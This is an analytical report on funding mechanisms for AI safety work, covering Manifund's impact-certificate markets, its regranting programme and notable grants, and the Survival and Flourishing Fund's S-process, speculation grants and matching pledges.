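The best projects in this round had received no money from investors, and Manifund concluded that an ordinary prize would have worked just as well.

In 2023, certificates accounted for 34 of the 88 projects funded through Manifund but only $45,000 of the $2.06 million. Almost all the remaining money went to ordinary grants, many of them made by regrantors.

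### The ACX Grants market of 2024

The last and largest trial began in March 2024. ACX Grants had received 351 proposals and given $1.35 million to 33 of them, and the market let rejected applicants look for investors. About 140 eligible applicants had expressed interest, but only 44 had finished the paperwork when Astral Codex Ten announced the market, though more joined later. Twelve projects reached their minimum funding, raising about $50,000 in total at a combined valuation of about $200,000. They raised roughly $4,000 each on average, a tenth of the average direct grant.

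Investors chose from projects that Alexander had turned down. Many were good ideas that he lacked the money to fund or the expertise to assess, but he had already funded the most obviously promising applications. The projects also ranged from chicken welfare law to a psychiatry journal, which made them hard to compare.

Halfway through, Manifund tried to attract more interest by giving people $500 each to invest. It received 26 applications within days and accepted 24. Anton Makiievskyi, the donor who paid for this, gave one investor another $5,000 after reading the investor's comments on the proposals. The group directed about $17,000 of his money, roughly a third of the total in the market. Most of the investors enjoyed it, and the 17 who answered a survey gave it an average rating of 3.8 out of 5. Some disliked being asked to seek a profit. Project leaders liked talking to the investors.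 This part succeeded in involving more people in choosing grants, but it did not need certificates.

At least two of the funded projects concerned AI. In *Run a public online Turing Test with a variety of models*, Cameron Jones (posting as camrobjones) asked for $5,000 to study whether people could tell language models from humans in conversation. The project raised $1,999 and led to a paper that received wide press coverage. In a thank-you note on Manifund, Jones told backers that the project would probably have languished without them. This is the clearest case of certificate money making a difference to AI research, though the evidence for it is that note. Chen praised the paper but said that most AI researchers no longer considered the Turing test a meaningful evaluation.

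The other was AI Safety Tokyo, which runs reading groups and events in Japan. It sold certificates for its first year of work, which its founder had already funded. Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding* lists it among the successes. The sale rewarded past work, but the buyers were investors who would need someone else to pay them later.

### Did the retroactive funders pay?

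The 2024 market had five possible buyers: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the next round of ACX Grants, and three funds run by EA Funds, for animal welfare, the long-term future and building the effective altruism movement. Together they gave away somewhere between $5 million and $33 million a year. They agreed to pay for a finished project what they would have granted if it were a new application certain to succeed.

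The five funders promised to consider buying certificates but did not commit to spending any particular sum. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* (2024) lists only four of the five and says they had "expressed interest". Alexander warned investors that better applications might use up his money and that he would not buy certificates worth less than half their starting price. He also warned that many projects would suit only one or two of the five funders.

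Manifund expected the payments in 2025, but there is no known public record that any of the five funders has bought a certificate from this market. In October 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced 42 new grants and added that Alexander had not "gotten to the impact certificates yet". He may have meant the 2024 certificates or new ones. Manifold's betting page, *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back*, records no result, and Manifund's 2026 retrospective mentions no payments.

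One investor's account also suggests that no money had arrived. Almost two years after investing, Dony Christie still held $350 of certificates on Manifund, most of them in the Turing test project, and had a balance of $150. That balance is exactly what would remain from a $500 budget if nobody had bought the certificates from Christie. A funder could still have bought other certificates without announcing it.

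The investors had bought at a total valuation of about $200,000 for the 12 projects, so they would have broken even only if the funders had valued the projects at least that highly. The funders could have afforded this, since it was 4% of their yearly giving at the low end of the range and less than 1% at the high end. But no funder had set the money aside, and investors who wait two years without hearing whether they will be paid have little reason to invest again.

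### Why so few people took part

Manifund thought retroactive funders were the hardest of the three groups to recruit. Most donors want their money to make something happen, and paying for finished work can feel like paying for nothing. The benefit comes later, when other people start projects because they have seen a funder keep its promises. A small fund gets little of that benefit, so it has the same reason to leave the funding to others as any other contributor to a public good.

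Good investors were also scarce. They had to do a grantmaker's job for the chance to win a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and after 2023 they could only give their winnings to charity. Manifund had hoped investors would seek out promising projects and help them, but saw little sign of this. One researcher who had raised $540 in the forecasting round admitted delivering none of the promised code, data or paper, and said the money had bought much less attention than expected.

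The rules also put people off. Before investing $500, a newcomer had to understand valuations, shares, an auction and what a future buyer would value. Manifund once simplified the auction, but that made things worse. It returned to the original auction for the 2024 market, and people again found it confusing.

Slow feedback made these problems harder to fix. After the first investments in 2023, Manifund had to wait six months for the projects to finish, and it set up its regranting programme in the meantime. It could test roughly one change to the market a year. Monthly valuations did not solve this, because a project's value took just as long to become clear.

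A bigger market would help with some of these difficulties. Professional investors would learn the rules if they could direct millions of dollars, and judging would cost less relative to the money being awarded. In the forecasting round, five judges assessed 18 projects, at about $350 in payments per assessment. But the value of research would not become clear any sooner in a bigger market, and AI safety research would usually take longer than a forecasting tool to show its value.

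The trials also give no sign that investors chose projects better than a grantmaker would have, although better selection is supposed to provide most of the gain from certificates. In the forecasting round, investors passed over a project the judges valued highly, and in the Community Fund they missed the best projects. But there were too few investors, with too little at stake, for these results to count heavily against the theory.

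### What Manifund concluded in 2026

Manifund's 2026 retrospective opens with a conference where Christiano and Alexander were speaking. Chen offered a session there on the future of impact markets, but nobody signed up.

According to the retrospective, Manifund's original plan to prove the idea through small demonstrations did not work. The results at that scale did not justify the added complexity, because people with an investor's judgement are rare and coordinating them is expensive. Language models might lower the cost of valuing unusual projects, but Manifund has not tested this with real money.

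It still calls impact markets the best system it knows for coordinating large-scale philanthropy. It argues that markets already direct trillions of dollars and tens of thousands of people in the technology industry, and that AI safety will need something similar as new fortunes arrive. The comparison leaves out that technology investors expect to be repaid because people will buy a product or another company will buy the business. In charity, a retroactive funder has to repay investors, and Manifund found this role the hardest to fill. A large new donor could fill it by committing a budget in advance, but none of the trials shows that one would.

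For now, Manifund plans to practise by publishing estimates, in imaginary dollars, of what past work was worth, starting with grantmaking funds rather than the charities they support. If donors come to trust the estimates, some might eventually use them to decide what to pay. This is cheaper than running another small market and would test whether anyone can put a credible price on finished safety work, though not whether investors can predict that price.

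### Could safety groups become companies?

Manifund suggested that founders sell shares in companies instead of impact certificates. The suggestion includes public benefit corporations, whose charters commit them to a social purpose as well as profit.

Shares would confuse people less than certificates did, but early funders might not get their money back. Suppose a funder pays $100,000 for 20% of a safety company, and a foundation later awards the company a $1 million prize. The funder would receive $200,000 before tax, but only if the company distributed the prize to its shareholders. Most safety groups would rather spend it on more research. If the company does that and never makes a profit, the shares may earn the funder nothing.

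The foundation could instead buy the early funder's shares for $200,000. None of that money would reach the researchers, and the foundation would own a fifth of a company that might never be worth anything. The shares would in effect be an impact certificate, and buying them would require the same willingness to pay for past work that was missing in 2024.

Companies that can sell something have another way to repay investors. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, began with eight people in 2023 and has grown to about forty. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) estimates that Apollo's public benefit corporation raised about $20 million in 2026, and counts this as a roughly tenfold return on $335,000 that Manifund's regrantors helped provide in 2023. The return is notional because the early money was a grant. Shares might have earned a different amount, depending on the company's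 valuation and how much of it later investors bought. Still, Apollo shows that private investors will put large sums into some safety work.

ACX Grants suggests how many charitable projects might suit this approach. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* estimates that about a fifth of the programme's grants went to would-be startups, together worth around $50 million. If Alexander had taken the 5% that very early investors usually get, his shares would have been worth $2.5 million, against about $3 million spent on all the grants. If the startups received a fifth of that money, the shares would be worth about four times the grants those startups received. But much of the value came from one company, and the other four-fifths of the grants went to projects with no shares that anyone would want to buy.

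Alexander has looked into combining grants with investment. *ACX Grants*, an archive of his announcements, includes a request for a lawyer to draft a grant that would turn into shares if the recipient became a startup. But he thought investing would mean more legal work, and that it might be awkward for a fund that owned part of one company to give money to a competitor.

Selling shares suits AI safety groups with paying customers, such as those that sell security software or test models for AI companies. It works poorly when the result is a published method that anybody can use, which is the kind of work that markets undersupply. METR, the training programme MATS and Lightcone are nonprofits, and gifts to them are usually tax-deductible, whereas buying shares would not be.

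Becoming a company could also change what a group can say. METR refuses money from the OpenAI Foundation. An evaluator with shareholders to repay would find that harder, because its best customers would be the companies whose models it tests.

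## Regranting budgets to individual experts

The $500 budgets in Manifund's 2024 market let people outside the usual foundations choose projects, and would have done so without certificates. Regranting uses much larger budgets and no certificates. A donor divides a sum among several people, called regrantors, who can each approve a grant without asking the others. They can also offer money to people who haven't applied for it.

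On Manifund, a regrantor usually talks to the recipient, recommends a sum and writes an explanation. Staff then check that the grant is legal and fits Manifund's charitable purpose. Manifund can veto any grant but expects to defer to the regrantor in most cases. It publishes the names, the amount and the regrantor's reasons, and advises people with sensitive projects to apply to other funders.

### From the Future Fund to Manifund

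The FTX Future Fund pioneered the method. It started with 20 regrantors in February 2022 and had more than 100 by April. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The fund's staff screened each recommendation for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund also paid its regrantors, based partly on whether it later backed the projects they had found.

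By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Sixty of these, worth $11 million, concerned AI. Eleven awards of $500,000 or more made up $23 million of the total, so most of the money depended on a few decisions. Manifund later put the six-month total at about $100 million, but that is close to the amount the fund had set aside and may not be the amount it paid out. The fund planned to review the results after the trial ended that autumn, and then collapsed with FTX in November.

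Manifund began its own regranting programme in 2023, when an anonymous donor who liked the Future Fund's version offered $1.5 million. Regrantors supplied about $1.9 million of the $2.01 million in ordinary grants that Manifund paid that year. Across all its programmes, 27 technical AI safety projects received $1.57 million and ten AI governance projects received $112,000, with some projects counted in both categories.

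The programme has run every year since. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public record of every regrant, lists 331 grants to 201 projects up to June 2026, totalling $5.1 million. The 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, accounts for 146 of the grants and $2.0 million. Subtracting that and the grants made before 2024 leaves roughly $1.2 million for 2024 and early 2025. The 2025 cycle's $2.0 million is about 0.6% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety and related work in 2025.

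### Large and small budgets

In 2023 the anonymous donor chose five well-known people and gave them large budgets. Manifund added eleven people with small budgets, including some who had hardly made a grant before.

| | Large budgets | Small budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 5 | 11 |
| Budget per person | up to about $400,000 | about $50,000 |
| Total | $1.4m | $400,000 |
| Grants they initiated | 5 | 11 |
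| Grants they supported | 15 | 41 |
| Manifund's own rating | 7 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 |

Both groups initiated one grant per person, but they differed in how often they joined and discussed other people's grants. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, made nine grants from a large budget. If those nine are among the 15, the other four people supported only six between them. Manifund's explanation was that such people are busy, and that $400,000 is too little to justify spending much time looking for projects.

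Much of the large regrantors' money was still unspent in December. In the last weeks of the year, three of them recommended more grants than the budget could cover, and Manifund had to reject two that it would normally have approved. It doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared in December. More likely, the regrantors could have funded the same projects earlier or found better ones. A year-end deadline gets the money spent, but it also encourages regrantors to delay their grants.

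Manifund tried to reward good choices during the year as well. It gave Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, who had a small budget, another $50,000 each for regrants that its *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* calls excellent.

For 2025, Manifund set budgets at $100,000 or more and looked for people with about five hours a month to spare (Manifund, 2025). The year-end rush did not return, with about 13% of the cycle's money going out in its last three months. But inactivity remained a problem, as three of the first ten regrantors announced made none of the 146 grants on record. Manifund counts 13 regrantors for the cycle, while the record lists 14, two of whom gave $100 each.

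Three-quarters of the 2025 grants were for about $10,000 or less, and eight projects received 56% of the money. Forethought, which studies how to prepare for AI systems far more capable than people, received $365,000 from five regrantors. Other grants paid for travel to conferences, a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI, and videos on free speech in Britain. A committee would probably have turned down some of these.

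### What became of the best-known grants

When Manifund (2026) appealed for money for its next round, it singled out the following successes.

| Recipient | Regrants | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 in 2023 | Became part of Resolution in 2026 |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 in 2023 | Tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release |
| WMDP | $190,000 in 2024 | A set of 3,600 questions that measures a model's knowledge of dangerous weapons and hacking |
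| ChinaTalk | $38,000 in 2023–24 | Grew from a part-time newsletter to five full-time staff |
| Robert Long | $7,200 in 2023 | Founded Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems might have welfare |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 in 2023 | Built interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use |

The grant to Long is the best evidence that a regrantor can find something a foundation would miss. Long, an expert on AI consciousness, wanted to do experiments with leading AI companies but was unsure whether to ask for support. Joel Becker, a regrantor with a small budget, paid for five weeks of Long's time so he could do the research instead of applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos a year later. It has since raised more than $2 million and carried out a welfare evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the first that a developer had officially commissioned.

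Neuronpedia's case is similar, since the $2,500 was its first funding. The project began as a game and later became research software, so the regrantors had backed a capable person more than a plan. Joseph Bloom received a separate $25,000 grant for six months of independent research and later worked with Neuronpedia on tools that many interpretability researchers use.

Apollo is a weaker example because it would very likely have existed without the regrants. It had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the regrants supplied about a seventh of its early money.

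Manifund chose these cases after their results were known. It asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank all its past regrants and published the first five and the eighth. The six recipients in the table received about 14% of the money the programme has given, and their success is weak evidence of how the rest was spent.

### Grants that suited regranting less well

Manifund has also published criticism of its own programme, which few funders do. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, reviewed six grants soon after joining the staff and judged three of them a poor fit:

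- **Epoch AI, $200,000.** Leopold Aschenbrenner, founder of the investment firm Situational Awareness, paid for the pilot of a new AI benchmark. The proposal was confidential, so other funders could learn little from it. Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson worried that AI companies might use such benchmarks to train more capable models.
- **Center for AI Safety, $250,000.** Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, used his budget for AI Frontiers, a publication that the centre was launching and that he now edits. A donor who wanted to support the centre could have given to it directly.
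- **SaferAI, $100,000.** Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, backed this French policy organisation. Richardson thought it might be growing faster than its inexperienced leaders could manage.

Two of the regrantors disagreed. Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers was only a few weeks old and suggested judging him by WMDP, which he said had similar characteristics. Gleave replied that SaferAI was one of very few European policy groups with any influence and could not take Open Philanthropy's money.

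Austin Chen added that the recipients might deserve much more funding, but he complained that the three grants were large, went to established organisations and came from a single, very busy person. A programme meant to act like an early investor gains little by topping up groups that other funders already know. The three grants totalled $550,000, about 18% of what regrantors gave before the 2025 cycle.

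Regrantors are still tempted to support familiar organisations. In the 2025 cycle, four of them gave Lightcone $135,000. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, put in about half of his remaining budget, though he had meant to fund individual researchers. The donors argued, reasonably, that Lightcone struggles to get money from the usual sources. Manifund judges a grant by whether it reaches work that would otherwise go unfunded, and a well-known group can meet that test if large funders avoid it for other reasons.

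### Did Timaeus return 53 times the money?

Manifund's boldest claim for regranting is a 53-fold return on Timaeus, calculated by comparing the $599,700 raised in 2023 with 20% of Resolution's $160 million grant. On that basis, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting budget to date of $5.2 million (Manifund, 2026).

The 20% share credited to Timaeus is an assumption. Four of the seven founders Resolution named came from Timaeus, which would suggest a share of more than half. Manifund chose a lower figure because Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK's AI Security Institute, may deserve much of the credit. Coefficient Giving describes Resolution as led by Irving, and it might have given him a similar sum without Timaeus. The public record does not establish the share, and the estimate is proportional to it.

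Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states that $108 million of the grant is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the research needs.

The table shows the combined effect of these doubts and the dilution Manifund left out, again assuming later donors took 20% of the project in each of the next three years.

| Timaeus's share of the credit | Grant counted | Return, ignoring dilution | Return after dilution | Value of the $143,000 |
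|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $160m | 133-fold | 68-fold | $9.8m |
| 20% | $160m | 53-fold | 27-fold | $3.9m |
| 20% | $108m | 36-fold | 18-fold | $2.6m |
| 10% | $160m | 27-fold | 14-fold | $2.0m |
| 10% | $108m | 18-fold | 9-fold | $1.3m |

With Manifund's own 20%, the regrant no longer pays for the whole programme. For it to do so after dilution, Timaeus would need credit for at least 27% of the full grant.

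The result also depends on treating early dollars as far more valuable than later ones. Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus $3.5 million in 2025, which paid for much more research than the first $599,700 did. If every dollar got equal credit, the return would be at most about eightfold. Equal credit is unfair to the first donors, who took more risk, but there was no market price for that risk.

The more serious problem is that the size of a grant depends on the expected cost of the work as well as the funder's opinion of it. If Resolution could do the same research with half the computing power, it would need less money, and the calculated return on Timaeus would fall. If Resolution's research produced nothing useful, the return would still be 53-fold, because the calculation counts only what Coefficient Giving decided to pay.

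Manifund chose Timaeus as its example after seeing how well it had done, and suggests it may be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. Comparing one success with the cost of the whole programme is a fair way to allow for failures, as venture capitalists do, but a single success is poor evidence about the next round. If regrantors find one such project in every 200 on average, there is a 37% chance that the next 200 will include none. Manifund published the figure while raising money and repeated it in its appeal to donors, so it had a reason to choose generous assumptions.

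Jesse Hoogland, who led Timaeus, says the regrants let the team start months earlier and that the regrantors' public comments helped it win money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have raised the later money anyway. The evidence therefore better supports a more modest claim, that the $143,000 seems to have helped a promising group start a few months sooner and gain some credibility, which may well have been worth the money.

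### Speed and local knowledge

Manifund says it can get money into a recipient's bank account within a week of a regrantor's recommendation. In 2023 the researcher Ethan Perez told Aschenbrenner that the junior researchers he was mentoring had run short of computing power. A couple of days later Aschenbrenner gave them $200,000, and another $200,000 two months later, after seeing their progress.

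Foundations have since become faster. Coefficient Giving confirmed the $160 million six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. Regranting still has a clearer advantage for small grants, because a large foundation can seldom spare staff to assess a $5,000 request. Longview, for example, rarely considers grants below $200,000.

The other argument, made by Manifund, is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because almost everyone in a field knows of a few good opportunities. Hubinger could judge the Timaeus team because he had been Hoogland's mentor. An outside donor would have known only that Hubinger was an expert, but regranting let the donor use his knowledge of other people.

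This kind of knowledge may run out quickly. Becker had expected to find projects through his large professional network, but only one of his eight grants came from asking people in it for recommendations. He thought his returns fell sharply after about the first $10,000, by which point he had made the grant to Long, though he still considered the later grants worthwhile. If other regrantors are like him, a programme should grow by adding regrantors rather than by giving existing ones more money.

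### Friends, students and colleagues

Regrantors learn about unknown researchers by teaching them, working with them or meeting them socially, and these ties can bias their judgement. Manifund does not try to separate this knowledge from the possible bias. In its advice for 2025, Manifund says it would rather see Hubinger fund people he has mentored than the programme through which he mentors them, because his students have less money and are harder for others to spot.

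Regrantors may fund projects they advise or take part in, after a closer check by Manifund, but they generally cannot pay their own salaries. These rules allowed Hendrycks to support a publication run by his own organisation.

The choice of regrantors raises the same question. A commenter on Manifund's 2023 announcement objected that Rachel Weinberg had received a $50,000 budget despite having little experience and being in a relationship with Chen. Chen replied that he and Weinberg had recently married, that he had consulted advisers before hiring her to build the website, and that they both needed budgets to test it. Weinberg later joined Hubinger in funding Timaeus. One good grant does not show that the choice was fair, but a stranger could challenge it because Manifund had published the regrantors' names.

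Regranting also tends to keep money within existing networks. Several of the 2025 regrantors, including Hobbhahn, had earlier worked at organisations that received regrants. Promoting successful recipients gives budgets to people who know how to start a project, but researchers in a country or field where nobody has a budget may have no access to this funding. Manifund accepts public applications partly for this reason, but found in 2023 that regrantors generally preferred projects they had initiated themselves.

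### When one person can say yes

Letting each regrantor act alone makes unusual projects, both good and bad, more likely to be funded. Suppose a team with a harmful project approaches 13 regrantors, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one will approve it. Requiring two approvals would cut this to 14%, but it would also make a valuable project that few people understand less likely to be funded. If each regrantor had a 10% chance of recognising that project's worth, its chance of funding would fall from 75% to 38%.

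Manifund relies on its veto and on publicity to catch harmful grants. The Epoch grant shows a limit to both. Manifund approved it, and because the details were confidential, outsiders could not assess the danger that Richardson later described.

Separate budgets can also make regrantors too slow to act. Chen recalled a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo in which everyone thought the groups were obviously good but nobody was sure whose budget should fund them. The free-rider problem arose here even though the regrantors were giving away somebody else's money. One reader of the Timaeus essay suggested repaying small funders when a larger one later backs the same project, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its fast early grants.

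### Budgets that AI company employees pay for themselves

For 2026, Manifund aimed to raise $2 million to $5 million. With $2 million, it first planned to give 10 to 15 people $100,000 each. Manifund's later list, *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), has 34 names and proposes $50,000 for each, which is closer to the small budgets that worked better in 2023. Not everyone on the list had agreed to take part.

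The list puts six employees of leading AI companies in a separate category: Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, and Hubinger, Perez and three others at Anthropic. Becker, listed as a previous regrantor, now works at Anthropic too. Manifund considers company employees some of its best regrantors. They had good judgement in the past too, but little spare cash until their shares rose in value. Manifund wants them to fund part of their budgets themselves. It tried this with Leo Gao, an AI researcher. According to *Find funding fast*, Gao sent Manifund a plan for very small grants and launched the programme the same day.

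Anyone with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 can become a self-funded regrantor. Many charitable giving accounts can pay only registered charities, which excludes most independent researchers and new groups. Manifund is a charity, so it can receive the money, sign the agreements and pass the money on. It can also make loans and investments, and any proceeds return to the regrantor's account for reuse. Jueyan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has used this arrangement to lend $400,000 to the research lab Ink & Switch and invest $750,000 in two companies.

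Self-funding removes the programme's previous main constraint, which was raising money for regrantors' budgets. In 2023 Manifund hoped that good regrants would attract donations to these budgets, but most individual donors preferred to choose projects themselves. People also have more reason to be careful when they spend their own money.

But this is no longer quite regranting, since the donor and the expert are now the same person. No outside donor can move the budget to somebody else if the grants go badly. Self-funding also ties the programme more closely to one company, because most of the AI company employees on the list work at Anthropic, and much of their wealth may be in its shares. Even if they are excellent judges of technical research, they may hesitate to fund a campaign for laws that would slow their employer down. Manifund's list also includes Michael Trazzi, who organises protests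 against the race to build more powerful AI, and his budget would have to come from somebody else.

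## How the S-process and Lightcone Commons combine evaluators and funders

Manifund's regrantors held separate budgets, so when several liked the same group, they had to work out who would pay. The S-process uses an algorithm to decide this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used it since 2019 to turn a few evaluators' opinions into grants, which Jaan Tallinn and sometimes other donors fund. The S stands for "simulation", because the funder and evaluators can try out many ways of dividing the money before committing to one.

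### From value curves to grants

The method depends on marginal value, which is the value of one more dollar to a project given what it already has. A group's first $100,000 may pay for its only researcher, while its tenth may just add to its savings. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) and its later announcements describe a round that works roughly like this:

1. Each evaluator draws a curve for each project they assess, showing how the value of another dollar falls as the project receives more.
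2. The evaluators discuss the projects and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much the funder values letting each of them direct another dollar.
4. The algorithm lets the evaluators take turns. At each turn, an evaluator gives a small sum to the project where it would do the most good by that evaluator's own curves, counting the money it has already received from everyone.
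5. The funder looks at the result, makes any final changes and settles the grants.

Suppose a funder lets two evaluators, Dana and Eli, each direct $100,000 in steps of $50,000. The candidates are an interpretability lab, a policy group and a theorist with an unusual idea. The table shows how many points each evaluator gives to each additional $50,000 for a candidate.

| Evaluator and project | First $50,000 | Second | Third |
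|---|---|---|---|
| Dana: lab | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Dana: policy group | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Dana: theorist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eli: lab | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Eli: policy group | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Eli: theorist | 80 | 65 | 20 |

Dana goes first and gives the lab $50,000, a grant she values at 100 points. Eli gives the theorist $50,000, which he values at 80 points. Dana then gives $50,000 to the policy group, because she values its first $50,000 at 80 points and the lab's second $50,000 at only 70. Eli gives the theorist another $50,000, because he values it at 65 points and the lab's second $50,000 at 60.

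The theorist receives $100,000, although Dana thinks the theorist's work is worthless, and the lab and the policy group receive $50,000 each. If the funder had averaged the two evaluators' points and paid for the four best steps, the lab would have received $150,000, the policy group $50,000 and the theorist nothing.

One enthusiast can therefore get a project funded, but only with money the funder has entrusted to them. If the funder trusted Dana more and let her direct $150,000 and Eli $50,000, the theorist would get $50,000 and the lab $100,000. Eli also has to give up funding other projects to support the theorist, which discourages him from spending on a whim.

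Dana could do better by lying. Suppose she pretends that the lab is worthless and spends her $100,000 on the policy group. Eli still gives his first $50,000 to the theorist, but he then gives his second $50,000 to the lab because it has no money. By Dana's true points, the grants are now worth 240 instead of 180, because she has got Eli to pay for a project they both like.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has evaluated projects for the fund four times. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he accepts that people can game the process somewhat, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious and that the fund is unusually good at shutting out anyone who tries. That is plausible when a dozen evaluators read each other's notes. Others would easily spot Dana's lie if she had praised the lab in conversation, but would find it much harder if she had kept quiet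 about it.

### How much the funder's trust matters

In 2025 twelve evaluators worked in three tracks. The Freedom Track looked for work against concentrations of power, the Fairness Track for uses of AI that help people with little power, and the Main Track for anything that might help humanity survive and flourish. Evaluators could support projects outside their own track, and often did. The table uses figures from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

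| Track | Evaluators | Expected | Recommended | Per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6m–$12m | $14.97m | $2.5m |
| Freedom | 3 | $2m–$4m | $13.99m | $4.7m |
| Fairness | 3 | $2m–$4m | $1.80m | $0.6m |

The three Freedom evaluators directed almost eight times as much money as the three Fairness evaluators, though the fund had expected the two tracks to be the same size. Since evaluators could choose projects from any track, the gap probably reflects how much Tallinn trusted each person's judgement. The funder can thus make a round with twelve evaluators depend heavily on three of his choice.

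A "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everybody else's, allocated the remaining $3.58 million. It gave 42% of its money to three well-established organisations: the research group FAR.AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. It gave nothing to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which received $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from the Freedom Track. This may be because others had already given MIRI plenty, not because the average evaluator thought MIRI worthless.

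Of the 88 projects on the fund's list, 33 had support from the human evaluators of only one track, and these received about $5.5 million, or 16% of the total. Some of the 33 may have had several supporters, because the published figures do not separate the evaluators within a track. Still, the figures suggest that the S-process often lets a minority of evaluators fund a small project, while most of the money goes to projects with wider support.

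The curves are still useful after the funder has stopped paying, because they also show where the next dollar should go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives other donors recommendations beyond what Tallinn funded.

### Early grants that the main round repays

A round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a researcher whose salary is about to run out. The fund therefore has "speculators", people chosen by Tallinn or one of its advisers, who can approve speculation grants at any time. Most recipients get the money within a month. If the main round later backs the same project, its award first refills the speculator's budget, and the project gets whatever is left.

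Repayment is meant to stop donors from waiting for each other. According to Lightcone Commons, a newer platform built on the S-process, investors compete to back a good company first, but "in nonprofit funding, everyone wants to be last". A donor who waits may find that someone else has funded the project, and can then spend their own money on projects that nobody else likes.

Suppose a speculator has $100,000, and a promising group needs $40,000 now. The speculator thinks there is an 80% chance that the main round will award the group at least that much. Without repayment, funding the group now would use up $40,000, probably on something the main round would have paid for anyway. With repayment, the speculator has an 80% chance of getting the $40,000 back, so the grant costs the budget $8,000 on average. If the main round awards $100,000, the group receives the remaining $60,000, so its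 total is the same as if the speculator had waited, but the first $40,000 arrives months earlier.

Repayments also let the budget fund more grants. If the main round repays 80% of what speculators spend, $100,000 can eventually support $500,000 of early grants. The arrangement resembles selling a share of a future reward, except that the payer has already agreed to pay and the money refills a charitable budget instead of going to an investor.

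The disadvantage is that speculators do best by guessing what the evaluators will like. A $40,000 grant to a project with only a 10% chance of an award reduces the speculator's budget by $36,000 on average, so a speculator with unusual taste soon runs out of money. Turn-taking reduces this problem, since the project needs to impress only one evaluator with enough money to direct.

Speculators also largely control which applications reach the evaluators, so a project that no speculator likes will usually fail before any evaluator has compared it with the rest. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Evaluators can add others themselves, but rarely do.

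In 2025 the evaluators recommended $34.33 million in grants, of which speculators had already awarded about $7.1 million. In seven cases the early grant exceeded the evaluators' recommendation, by $590,000 in total. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had received about $434,000 early, but the evaluators recommended only $289,000. These figures may overstate how well the speculators did, because they leave out early grants to groups that the evaluators then rejected entirely.

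### Matching pledges

In 2025 the fund also began offering part of its money as matching pledges. Tallinn promises to match a project's outside donations at a stated rate, up to a limit. With a one-to-one pledge of up to $300,000, a project that raises $200,000 from others gets another $200,000 from Tallinn, who keeps the remaining $100,000.

Pledges address the same waiting problem among small donors. Someone who expects Tallinn to fund a group anyway has little reason to give. When part of Tallinn's money depends on outside gifts, a donor's $1,000 brings the group $2,000 that it might not otherwise receive. The fund also wants its recipients to depend less on one donor.

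Applicants had a reason to accept these terms because the algorithm gave them credit for the outside money a pledge would attract. If $50,000 from Tallinn would bring one project $100,000 in total and another only $50,000, the first can win even if the evaluators like it somewhat less.

That credit is fair only if the outside money is new. Suppose the donors in the example would have given their $200,000 without any pledge. The pledge then brings in no extra money, and the project is $100,000 worse off than if Tallinn had given it $300,000 outright. If the donors would otherwise have supported another safety group, the pledge has only moved their money between groups, and the field as a whole has gained nothing.

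Pledges, which recipients could collect only by finding other donors, made up $9.7 million (28%) of the 2025 recommendations. They included $1.39 million for MIRI and $994,000 for PIBBSS, a research and training organisation.

### What the fund has paid for

The next table adds up the rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, plus the 2025 rounds and the main 2026 round.

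| Year | Total |
|---|---|
| 2019 (one round) | $2.0m |
| 2020 | $5.4m |
| 2021 | $19.4m |
| 2022 | $18.1m |
| 2023 | $42.3m |
| 2024 | $24.0m |
| 2025 | $34.9m |
| 2026, main round only | $63.1m |

That comes to about $209 million, more than three times what Gitcoin has distributed through quadratic funding in a similar period. The 2023 figure includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a related programme. From late 2023 on, the totals show what the fund recommended or expected to pay, and some grants may have fallen through. The 2025 total is slightly higher than $34.33 million because it includes the $590,000 by which early grants exceeded the recommendations.

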